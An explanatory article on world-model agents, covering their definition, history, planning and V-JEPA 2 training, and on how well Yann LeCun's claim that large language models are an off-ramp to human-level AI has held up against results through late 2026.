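# World-model agents and the claim that language models are an off-ramp to advanced AI

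## What a world-model agent is

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. A world-model agent is a robot or program that uses such a model to choose its actions, either by planning with the model or by practising in simulations it generates. The idea comes from psychology, and machine-learning researchers have worked on it since 1990. It drew wide attention and substantial funding in 2025 and 2026, partly because some prominent researchers think it leads to human-level AI and that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, do not. The best known is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who calls large language models an off-ramp on the road to human-level AI. He left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs).

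### Predicting the next state

In its simplest form a world model is a function:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the environment at time t (where things are, how fast they are moving), aₜ is the action the agent takes, and sₜ₊₁ is the state one step later. A neural network learns f from data, typically records of actions and what happened after each one.

In real systems, the same action does not always have the same result, so the model usually gives a probability for each possible next state, written p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The agent also never sees the whole state, only camera images and sensor readings. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore define a world model in terms of an internal state. An encoder turns the history of observations and actions into a list of numbers, and the model predicts the next list, along with quantities such as a reward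 or a safety cost. The space of these lists is called the representation space, or latent space. Wang and colleagues point out that the list may leave out something important, since two situations can look the same for predicting reward but differ in a detail that determines which action is safe.

The agent can predict several steps ahead by feeding each predicted state back into f with another action. This sequence of predicted states is called a rollout. Any errors are fed back in too, so a rollout tends to get less reliable the longer it runs.

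A large language model (LLM) also predicts what comes next, but in text. Its basic training task is to estimate p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the probability of the next token (a word or part of one) given all the tokens so far. The key distinction, according to *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford University policy brief (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), is that a language model predicts how a text continues, while a world model predicts what happens if someone moves an object or opens a door. The formula for next-state prediction therefore has a separate variable, a, for the agent's action, whereas next-token prediction treats the agent's actions like anything else in the sequence.

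That contrast is about pretraining and poorly describes the LLM systems in use in December 2026. These systems take in images as well as text, and developers train them further with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. They also use tools, so an LLM agent can run code, read the error message and try something else. Such an agent acts, and its training reflects the consequences, but it usually lacks a separate component that predicts, before it acts, the state each candidate action would bring about.

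In Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026), Martial Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers picking up a coffee mug much more complex than predicting the next word in a sentence. The task involves the geometry of the scene, the movement of the hand and the contact with the cup.

### Planning, or practising in imagination

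Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup across a room to a table. It has a world model and a goal cost, which is a number that is low when a predicted outcome is close to what the robot's owner asked for (the cup on the table, still full) and high otherwise. The robot's planner considers three routes. For each route, it starts from the present state, uses the world model to predict the result of the first movement, feeds that prediction back in with the second movement, and so on to the end of the route. Then it uses the goal cost to score the final predicted state.

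| Route | Predicted outcome | Goal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Through the middle of the room | Cup on the table, almost full | 2 |
| Around the sofa | Cup on the table, half of it spilled in a tight turn | 5 |
| Behind the bookcase | Robot stuck in a gap, cup far from the table | 9 |

The robot picks the route with cost 2 but carries out only the first step. Then it looks at the room again and makes a new plan from its current position. This method is called model-predictive control. The robot replans because the last steps of a rollout are the least reliable and because rooms change. If somebody pushes a chair into the middle of the floor, the next predictions might give the middle route a cost of 7, and the robot will go around the sofa instead.

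The example with three routes is simplified. A robot that chooses among four movements at each of ten steps has about a million possible sequences, so real planners try a sample and concentrate on the promising ones. The planner in the example also minimises only the goal cost, whereas LeCun's safety proposal adds guardrail costs, terms meant to make a planner reject harmful plans.

The same robot could also use its world model to train in advance, instead of searching when it has to act. It could simulate thousands of trips across imaginary rooms and adjust a policy (a rule that goes straight from state to action) until the trips turn out well. This method, called imagination training, is reinforcement learning on rollouts from the model instead of in the real environment. When the robot later picks up a real cup, it can use the policy to act immediately, without running the world model.

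Planning takes computation at every step, but the owner can give the robot a new goal by changing the cost function. A trained policy acts quickly but may need more training before it can do something new. Wang and colleagues note that a policy can also retain biases from the experience the model generated, even after the model is no longer in use. They list model-mediated evaluation as a further use, in which researchers use the model to test other systems rather than to direct actions.

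Three families of world model matter most for the argument about LLMs:

- **Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA)**, LeCun's favoured design, predict the representation of missing or future input instead of its pixels, and Meta's V-JEPA 2 plans a robot's movements with such predictions.
- **Dreamer** is a line of agents that learn their behaviour by imagination training, most recently Dreamer 4, which practises inside a learned version of the video game Minecraft.
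- **Generative world simulators**, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, produce a video environment that a person or an agent can move around in and act on.

Genie 3 is a world model but not, by itself, a world-model agent. Danijar Hafner, who led the work on Dreamer 4, makes this distinction in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026). He describes his system as an agent with a world model inside it, which can try things out in the model and improve its decisions. The three families do not cover the whole field. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, plans with a model that predicts only what its search needs, such as rewards and the value of a position, without reproducing what the game looks like.

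### From Craik to a car-racing game

Accounts of world models usually start in 1943, when the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and can use it to try out alternatives before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea into early AI. In the late 1960s, a program called SHRDLU answered questions about toy blocks using a handmade model of a tabletop. Handmade models did not work in more complex settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model".

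A learned version followed soon after, in 1990, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described a control system with two neural networks. The controller chose actions, and what he called the world model learned to predict the next inputs from earlier inputs and actions. The same year, *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun and Moelle, 1990) used a learned model for planning. One network proposed a plan, and the method improved it by working backwards through a chain of copies of the world model. Thrun and Moelle tried it on a robotics task and on balancing a pole.

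These systems were small, and the approach stayed a specialist interest until *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) applied it to video games. The paper's agent had three parts. A vision network compressed each frame into a short list of numbers, z. A memory network predicted the next z from the current z, the action and a running summary of the past. A very small controller chose the action.

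For a car-racing game, they recorded 10,000 runs of random driving and trained the vision and memory networks on them, without any information about the score. Then they evolved the controller, which had only 867 adjustable numbers, to drive well. With the vision network alone, it averaged 632 points and wobbled on sharp corners. With the memory network's summary added, it averaged 906, above the 900 that counts as solving the game and the 838 of the best earlier entry. The agent did no planning, and it practised on the actual track. It drove better because the summary gave it information about what was likely to come next.

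In their other, more radical experiment, they trained the controller entirely inside the memory network's predictions of a game where the player dodges fireballs, then moved it to the real game. It survived there for an average of 1,092 time steps, above the 750 needed to solve the task, although the results varied a lot from run to run.

That success depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the imagined game is. At a low temperature, the controller scored 2,086 out of 2,100 in the imagined game and 193 in the real one, slightly worse than moving at random. In early trials, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imaginary monsters from ever firing, a trick that did not work in the real game. This is called model exploitation, which means choosing a plan that looks good only because the world model is wrong about it. Raising the temperature made the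 trick harder to use.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the 2018 paper as a revival of a 28-year-old design with new tools, which seems fair. Later systems, including Dreamer, adopted and modified the 2018 paper's split into vision, memory and controller.

### A term with several meanings

Reinforcement-learning researchers define a world model as the function f. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adds a predictor of reward to this definition and contrasts it with a much broader usage, in which a world model is any general-purpose simulator that can support reasoning about cause and effect. In *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), World Labs, the company that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, complains that the same term is used for a video generator producing impossible flames, a language model improvising a game and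 an accurate physics engine. Li proposes sorting them by what they output. Renderers output images, simulators output the state of a world, and planners output actions. LeCun said on a podcast, Fortune reported, that the term was quickly becoming a buzzword. For him, a world model is what lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions".

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the term "world model" has come to stand for everything that present AI systems lack, according to 蒋. She worries that the industry will use it as a label to cover every gap between today's AI and general intelligence. She argues that researchers do not know how much of the world such a model has to capture, or whether an internal picture of physical reality would produce the flexible intelligence people hope for.

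The looseness of the term "world model" matters in arguments about LLMs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained to predict the next word learns a world model, because text is a projection of the world (quoted in Mitchell, *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*). *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) describes the best-known test, in which researchers trained a small network only on sequences of legal Othello moves. A simple classifier could read the contents of the board from the network's internal activity with 99.5% accuracy, and altering that activity changed the moves the network predicted. If a world model is any internal representation of a situation, the network had one. But a later analysis found many local rules of thumb, some of them contradictory, instead of a compact general procedure, so the network may not meet a stricter definition. It was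 also tiny compared with a modern LLM, and the result does not settle whether LLMs have world models.

Mitchell advises judging any claimed world model by which questions it can answer, how much work it takes to get the answers, and whether it would help in a new situation. For the cup robot, that means asking whether its model can predict where the cup will be after a given movement, whether it can do so in time, and whether it still works in a different room.

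### Why the technical route could matter

A scenario premised on a technical route assumes that one engineering bet is correct and works out what would follow. Here the bet is that agents with learned world models reach human-level AI and that LLMs do not. The premise and its consequences need different evidence. The progress of LLMs bears on whether the premise is true. Whether a planner's guardrails would hold is a separate question, and the answer is worth knowing even for someone who thinks the premise unlikely. Mixed outcomes are also possible. One system could combine a language model with a world model, or an LLM could acquire a good world model from enough video. Quanta Magazine describes the second outcome as the bet that Google DeepMind and OpenAI are making. The closer the future comes to such a mixture, the less difference the choice of route would make.

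If the route does make a difference, it could change who leads. LLM developers began with text that anyone could collect from the web. World models that guide action need records of actions and their results, such as robot movements and the logs of vehicle fleets, and Zhang and colleagues call this the scarcest input. Whoever operates the robots and vehicles would have an advantage. The brief names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent among the leaders, together with startups such as AMI Labs and World Labs. (Li is one of its authors, so it is not a disinterested list. World Labs has since announced that it is joining the chipmaker AMD, according to World Labs' *Research & Insights*.)

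Timelines could also shift. If LLMs do not lead to human-level AI, extending the trend in their performance is a poor way to forecast when it will arrive. Planners are the least mature of Li's three categories, and Zhang and colleagues report that most robot demonstrations still consist of short, narrow tasks in controlled laboratories. This suggests a later date, unless progress on world models speeds up sharply.

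The route is attractive for safety because the planner minimises an explicit objective. Its designers can in principle write down what it must avoid and check each plan before the machine moves, but they can check only the predicted outcomes. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. If the robot's internal state has lost track of the obstacle, the model may predict a clear path, and the planner may choose that path without any penalty in its objective.

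## The claim that language models are an off-ramp, tested against the record

LeCun has defended the off-ramp claim for almost four years, with arguments specific enough to test. He has revised his position slightly during that time, as LLMs have changed a great deal.

### From a 2023 post to the premise of a company

LeCun first made the claim in a Twitter post, *On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp* (2023), on 4 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. At a Meta event in London in April 2024, he called an LLM "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the way to human-level intelligence, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI chief* (2024). He said AI systems lacked reasoning, planning, persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world. He added that LLMs would never reach human level "unless you change the architecture".

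LeCun's tone has not softened since. In October 2025, he told a symposium in Seoul that LLMs would be obsolete within five years (The Financial News, 2025). In a January 2026 interview with The New York Times, he warned that the industry was heading for a dead end (listed under NYU Courant Institute, *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry*, 2026). In April, he told an audience at Brown University that investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into the expectation that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence, an expectation he called "complete BS" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an investor in AMI Labs asked him whether today's models would get there, and he replied, "Absolutely no."

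He conceded to Gamble that LLMs work well in coding and mathematics, because reasoning in those fields is more or less manipulating symbols. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). He also said that day that outside mathematics and software, current AI only replays knowledge that people have accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

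### Three claims in one metaphor

"Off-ramp" can mean at least three things, and the evidence bears very differently on each. The text-only claim is that training a model to predict text is not enough by itself. The systems claim is that anything built around an LLM will fall short of human level, even after developers add images, reinforcement learning, tools and search. The research claim is that work on LLMs does not help anyone find an approach that will reach human level.

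LeCun has said things that fit each of these claims. Most of his arguments are about text, but his "absolutely no" sounds like the systems claim, and his "a distraction" sounds like the research claim.

LeCun's systems claim is hard to test because he defines LLM narrowly. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he says that a "pure LLM" does no search. Manyika brings up systems that generate many candidate answers and score them. LeCun agrees that this is a form of search, but he has already described such systems as "no longer pure LLMs". On that definition, almost no result could count against his claim about LLMs. We would also learn little from the claim about the products that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell, since none of them is a pure LLM any more.

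### Errors that pile up

LeCun's best-known argument is a formula from the slides of a Harvard lecture, LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% chance of error (e = 0.01), an answer of 100 steps is correct 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and an answer of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. On his slide, LeCun describes the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

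The arithmetic is right. But suppose the model still makes a mistake about every hundred steps, and notices and repairs 99 out of every 100 mistakes before it finishes. The rate of surviving errors then falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the probability of success over 1,000 steps becomes 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

The formula fails for LLM agents that can test their work and try again, because it assumes that errors are permanent, so that no later token can correct an answer once it goes wrong. That assumption was fair for a chatbot in 2023, which gave its first draft as its answer. LeCun pointed to a different assumption in 2024, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the formula treats errors as independent, which he called "a very strong assumption", according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. But the formula does not require independence. It follows exactly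 if a model that has made no error so far always has the same chance e of making one at the next step.

Correcting errors delays the decay but doesn't prevent it. If the rate of uncorrected errors is 0.0001 per step, the success rate falls back to 37% at 10,000 steps. LeCun's curve has some empirical support from *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord found that results from tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task.

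Models' failure rate has dropped quickly, however, so the claim that it was "not fixable" was wrong. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If Ord's curve still holds, the chance of failure per hour of work has fallen roughly 27-fold in 20 months.

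On the same curve, a model that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. Compounding error still matters for work where one failure in a hundred is too many, a point LeCun was still making to The New York Times in January 2026.

### Counting bytes

A second argument compares the text an LLM learns from with what a small child sees. LeCun has presented this calculation many times, and his inputs have changed over time. The table compares the version from his 2024 slides with the one he gave in a recent interview, which 杨 (2026) reports in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*.

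| | March 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 20 to 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each, or about 10¹⁴ bytes |
| A child's vision in 16,000 waking hours (four years) | 20 megabytes a second, or about 10¹⁵ bytes | 2 megabytes a second, or about 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child compared with LLM | About 50 times as much | About the same |

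In two and a half years, the child's estimated data advantage over language models fell from fiftyfold to nothing. Training sets grew, but most of the change comes from LeCun cutting his estimate of how much data the optic nerve carries to a tenth of the earlier figure. The person who compiled the Fridman highlights had spotted the problem with that earlier figure in 2024, after finding an estimate of about 2 megabytes a second.

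LeCun draws the same conclusion from the new calculation as from the old one, that text alone will never produce human-level AI. But if the two amounts of data are equal, the reason would have to be what the bytes contain rather than how many there are.

Bytes are a poor measure of how much a child can learn from vision. A child who looks at a white wall for an hour takes in about 7 gigabytes by LeCun's method and learns almost nothing. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, whereas people write down what they think is worth recording. The compiler of the highlights suspects that the visual stream's information content is several orders of magnitude lower than the raw figure. Children born blind are a harder problem for LeCun's argument, because they receive none of this data and still learn to reason, plan and understand everyday physics. LeCun would presumably answer that they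 have touch, which he thinks has a similar bandwidth to vision.

A better version of this argument is that people don't write down much of what everybody already knows, such as how hard to squeeze a paper cup, so more text may not supply it. But this argument is about what the training data covers, so it applies much less to models that also train on images and video, as the leading ones now do.

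### Thinking longer, and planning

An LLM produces each token with one pass through its network, and each pass takes about the same amount of computation. The total computation for an answer is therefore proportional to the number of tokens, whether the question is easy, hard or unanswerable. People think for longer about harder problems. LeCun told Fridman that this constant computation per token shows how primitive an LLM's reasoning is.

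But n varies. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train LLMs to write out their working before they answer, and these reasoning models write more when a problem is harder. A model that writes 50 tokens for one question and 50,000 for another uses a thousand times as much computation on the second. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so the longer working costs $2.

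William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal set out the theory in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). A transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, can solve only a restricted class of problems if it has to answer at once. If it can write down intermediate steps first, and the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length of the problem, it can in principle solve anything an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. LeCun was therefore wrong to generalise his correct claim about a single token to a system that can write as many tokens as it needs.

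He now objects that written reasoning is, as he told Gamble, "a very, very inefficient way" of pushing an LLM towards real reasoning. He would have the machine search in representation space and put only the result into words. He may well be right that this would take less computation, but the inefficiency of written reasoning doesn't show that LLMs are a dead end.

The argument about planning depends on what "planning" means. LeCun uses it to mean the kind of search the cup robot does when it compares routes, and he says in his 2024 slides that LLMs "can't plan their answer".

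There is direct evidence that language models plan ahead, at least on a small scale. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a modest commercial model, while it wrote rhyming couplets without extended reasoning. Before the model began a second line, it had represented possible final words for that line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

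Larger plans are visible in an agent's behaviour. An agent cannot finish a 27-hour software task without dividing it into parts, keeping track of them and giving up on approaches that fail. It does this largely by trial and error, without a separate world model of the kind LeCun wants. This works because mistakes in software are easy to find and undo. The agent can run the code and, if it crashes, restore the previous version. The cup robot cannot undo a spill. Where errors are permanent, (1 − e)ⁿ is again a reasonable model of the chance of success, and predicting consequences before acting is far more valuable. On these grounds alone, I would expect LLM agents to be strong at computer tasks and weak at physical ones such as kitchen work, and that is roughly what has happened.

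### LeCun's predictions and what happened

The clearest prediction came before the off-ramp post. On Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun described somebody pushing a table with an object on it. He believed that no text explains that the object moves with the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, chatbots were correctly answering what happens to the object.

| LeCun's statement | Date | Position in December 2026 |
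|---|---|---|
| No model trained on text will learn that an object moves with the table under it | January 2022 | Wrong within about a year |
| LLMs are not good at reasoning and mathematics | March 2024 | Wrong |
| LLMs are not good at using tools such as search engines and calculators | March 2024 | Wrong; LLM agents use them routinely |
| LLMs are not good at producing factual, consistent answers | March 2024 | Partly right; leading models still invent facts |
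| No robot can clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher after minutes of learning, as a ten-year-old can | March 2024 | Still right |
| LLMs will be obsolete within five years | October 2025 | Due in 2030 |

Some of LeCun's March 2024 statements fairly described the models people were using at the time. But he presented them as limits of the design, on a slide headed with the opinion that such models "suck".

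The record is most lopsided in mathematics. One of the same slides demonstrates an image generator with a request for a picture of a mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an intelligent robot. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026. That month Anthropic and then OpenAI also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

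LeCun's exemption for coding and mathematics covers all of this, but it does not obviously cover the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, including architecture, product design and video animation. Judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in results that Anthropic released in November 2026, and the next-best models in Anthropic's table scored about 21%. An agent that only replayed stored knowledge would struggle to satisfy a client with a particular brief. But Fable 5.2's work still fell short of the professional's on nearly three projects in five.

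Models also do poorly on tasks that require judgement. METR's November update included tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This fits LeCun's complaint, in his conversation with Manyika, that training by feedback gets very expensive once a person has to judge each answer.

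### Do LLMs contain world models?

If learning to predict text also produces a world model, much of the disagreement over routes to advanced AI goes away. The Othello experiments found an internal representation of the board in a small network, along with signs that the network relied on a collection of local rules. Later studies have continued to find both.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed the names of places and events into Meta's Llama 2 models. They found that a simple linear formula applied to the models' internal activity could recover approximate coordinates and dates, though nobody had trained the models to draw a map. This is evidence that language models learn where places are and when events happened, but it doesn't show that they can predict what happens when somebody acts.

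The best-known negative result, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), also involves a map. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models gave legal next turns almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' routes, it contained streets that do not exist, some at physically impossible angles. Closing 1% of the streets cut one model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The model gave good directions when the streets were unchanged, but a planner also has to handle changes.

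Vafa and other colleagues followed this with a test on physics, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets, and it learned to predict them accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, it did not recover Newton's law of gravitation. Its predictions fit different, incorrect laws for different samples of data.

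These specialised networks were trained only on routes or orbits, so although the results show that accurate prediction does not guarantee a sound model of the world, they do not establish that a general LLM lacks one. For example, a general LLM has been trained on text that covers Newton's laws, and it can write a program that calculates an orbit.

Developers can also train an LLM directly to predict the consequences of actions. *CWM: An Open-Weights LLM for Research on Code Generation with World Models* (2025) describes a language model that Meta researchers trained on records of running programs, so that it learned to predict how each line of code would change the program's variables. This is full next-state prediction, with the variables as the state and the line of code as the action, and the model does it by predicting tokens. However, computer programs are discrete and their states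 are easy to write down. LeCun's objection is that physical settings such as kitchens are continuous and their states are hard to write down.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, which builds LLMs, has argued for a view close to LeCun's. 杨 reports that Zahavy thinks LLMs lack the creative leap of human genius, and that AI systems need to run embodied simulations in virtual environments to build physical intuition before they derive formulas. The proofs of 2026 are evidence against the first claim, at least in mathematics. The second claim is compatible with an LLM that uses a simulator as a tool.

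None of the experiments described here used a model from late 2026. The evidence suggests that LLMs contain partial models of the world. These are good enough for many questions, but it is uncertain how reliable they are when something unusual changes.

### Physical skill and learning from little data

LeCun's case is strongest on examples that have barely changed, such as self-driving cars. In Seoul in October 2026, he pointed out that no company sells a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, while any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) quotes him concluding that language turned out to be easy for machines and the real world did not. Driverless taxis do carry passengers in several cities, but their developers needed far more driving data than any teenager gets.

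The leading approach to robots today grew out of LLMs. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands, and usually starts from a network pretrained on text and images. Gamble describes two obstacles. Good training data comes mostly from people operating robots by remote control, so the supply is limited by the number of robots and skilled operators. And what a model learns on one robot arm often needs substantial adaptation for another. The robotics company Generalist has got around the first obstacle by having people wear sensors during everyday tasks, and has collected roughly 500,000 hours of data. Its robots are still less dexterous than a four-year-old, who has been awake for about a thirtieth of that time.

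Results from 2026 show progress from a low base. Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs, presented a study in Seoul in October in which robots completed 70% of their tasks (김, 2026, *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*). That rate is too low for factory use. Anthropic reports that its November models made substantial progress on robotics evaluations and designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

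Physical reasoning from video has lagged as well. In *IntPhys 2* (2025), Florian Bordes and colleagues showed models pairs of simulated videos, one of which broke a basic physical rule, for instance by having an object vanish behind a screen. People were right almost every time, while most models did no better than chance. Those models are now about a year and a half old, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

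A related weakness is that LLMs learn poorly from little data, even in language. Children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to Alex Warstadt and colleagues' *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023). A large LLM trained on 20 trillion tokens sees something like 200,000 times as much. LeCun's comparison with the teenage driver is less fair, because it counts 20 hours of lessons and leaves out 17 years of watching the world. LLMs can also pick up a new task from a few examples after training. But nobody has explained why an LLM needs so much more text than a child to learn language.

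All of this is evidence of a gap in AI generally. No world-model agent can clear a dinner table after one demonstration either, so the evidence doesn't favour LeCun's route over LLMs.

### Which claims survive

The evidence doesn't settle whether models trained only to predict text could lead to advanced AI. Every leading developer has added images, reinforcement learning and tools, which suggests that they found text prediction insufficient, or at least a slow way to make progress. That does not prove LeCun's claim that text-only models will "never" get there, and nobody is now likely to test it. The claim matters less than in 2023 because the leading companies no longer build such models.

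The systems claim is much weaker than it was. In fields where they can check their work, systems built on LLMs have overcome compounding error, fixed computation and the lack of planning, the three problems that were supposed to rule out success in principle. The claim now rests on a bet that the same methods won't produce physical skill. An LLM-based robot that learned new chores as quickly as a child would refute it. If world-model agents learned that quickly first, while LLM-based robots continued to fail, LeCun would have a strong case.

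The research claim is wrong as stated. LeCun told Fridman that LLMs are an impressive demonstration that self-supervised learning works, and his own designs are based on self-supervised learning. Garrido, a researcher at LeCun's company, proposed in Seoul to combine world models with vision-language-action models, which came out of LLMs.

LLMs also do AI research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with unusual access to the company estimated how much AI was speeding up its work. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,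 and much of it could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. The estimate also concerns progress on LLMs, and the useless evaluation designs suggest that models are better at carrying out research than at choosing its direction. But an agent that can write and debug experiments for a day at a time can also do so for a world-model laboratory.

A weaker version of the research claim is harder to dismiss. LeCun could say that researchers would have found a better design sooner if investors had spread the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on LLMs across more approaches. AMI Labs raised over $1 billion in the middle of the LLM boom, so the boom has not completely cut off funding for alternatives, and it may have made investors more willing to fund them. Nobody can measure whether a different allocation would have worked faster.

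## V-JEPA 2: predicting in representation space and planning a robot's actions

In a 2022 position paper, LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts representations instead of pixels. In 2025 his team at Meta trained a large version, V-JEPA 2, on internet video and used it to plan the movements of robot arms. The robots handled cups and boxes in laboratories that were not in the model's training data, but a person had to break each longer task into stages.

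### Predicting a representation instead of a picture

Suppose a camera films someone pushing a cup across a garden table in front of a tree. A model that predicts the next frames pixel by pixel has to predict the cup's path, which follows from the push, and the position of every leaf, which nobody could predict. The leaves fill more of the picture than the cup, so they cause most of the error, and the model uses much of its capacity to reduce that error.

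A JEPA compares predictions with the list of numbers that an encoder computes from the video. If the encoder leaves out the exact positions of the leaves, the model no longer has to predict them. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe training on a single clip, which works like this:

1. The clip is a grid of small blocks of video, and the training program hides some of them.
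2. An encoder, E, turns the visible blocks, x, into representations.
3. A predictor, P, takes those representations and the positions of the hidden blocks, Δ, and outputs a predicted representation for each hidden block.
4. A second encoder, Ē, processes the whole clip, y, and produces the targets.
5. The program adjusts E and P to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

The quantity to minimise is:

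loss = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which means training does not adjust the second encoder to reduce the loss.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of training suits planning. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained the same small predictor on top of several ready-made video encoders and used it to plan in a simulated manipulation environment. With clean images, the V-JEPA encoders succeeded in nearly every episode, while an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels and another trained by contrasting examples failed in most. With corrupted or partly hidden images, V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 83 of 180 episodes, the contrastive encoder in 12 and the pixel encoder in 1. The encoders also differ in their training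 data, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap.

### How representations collapse

The loss has a trivial solution. If the encoders output zero for every clip, the predictor can output zero too, and the error is zero. A robot could not use such a model to plan, because a cup on the table and a cup on the floor would have the same representation and every plan would look equally good. This failure is called collapse. Pixel prediction avoids it because the model cannot change the pixels it has to match. In a milder form, called dimensional collapse, the representations vary along only a few directions and lose most of the information.

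V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse with a slow-moving target. The weights of the second encoder, θ̄, are a running average of the first encoder's weights, θ. After each training step:

θ̄ ← mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ

With m = 0.999, for example, the target encoder moves a thousandth of the way towards the current encoder at each step, so the two can't quickly drift together towards a constant. This usually works, but the objective doesn't rule out a constant output, which would still have zero loss. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, note that the method does not in general minimise any well-defined objective, which makes it hard to analyse. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compare the growing collection of such fixes to "a game of Whac-A-Mole".

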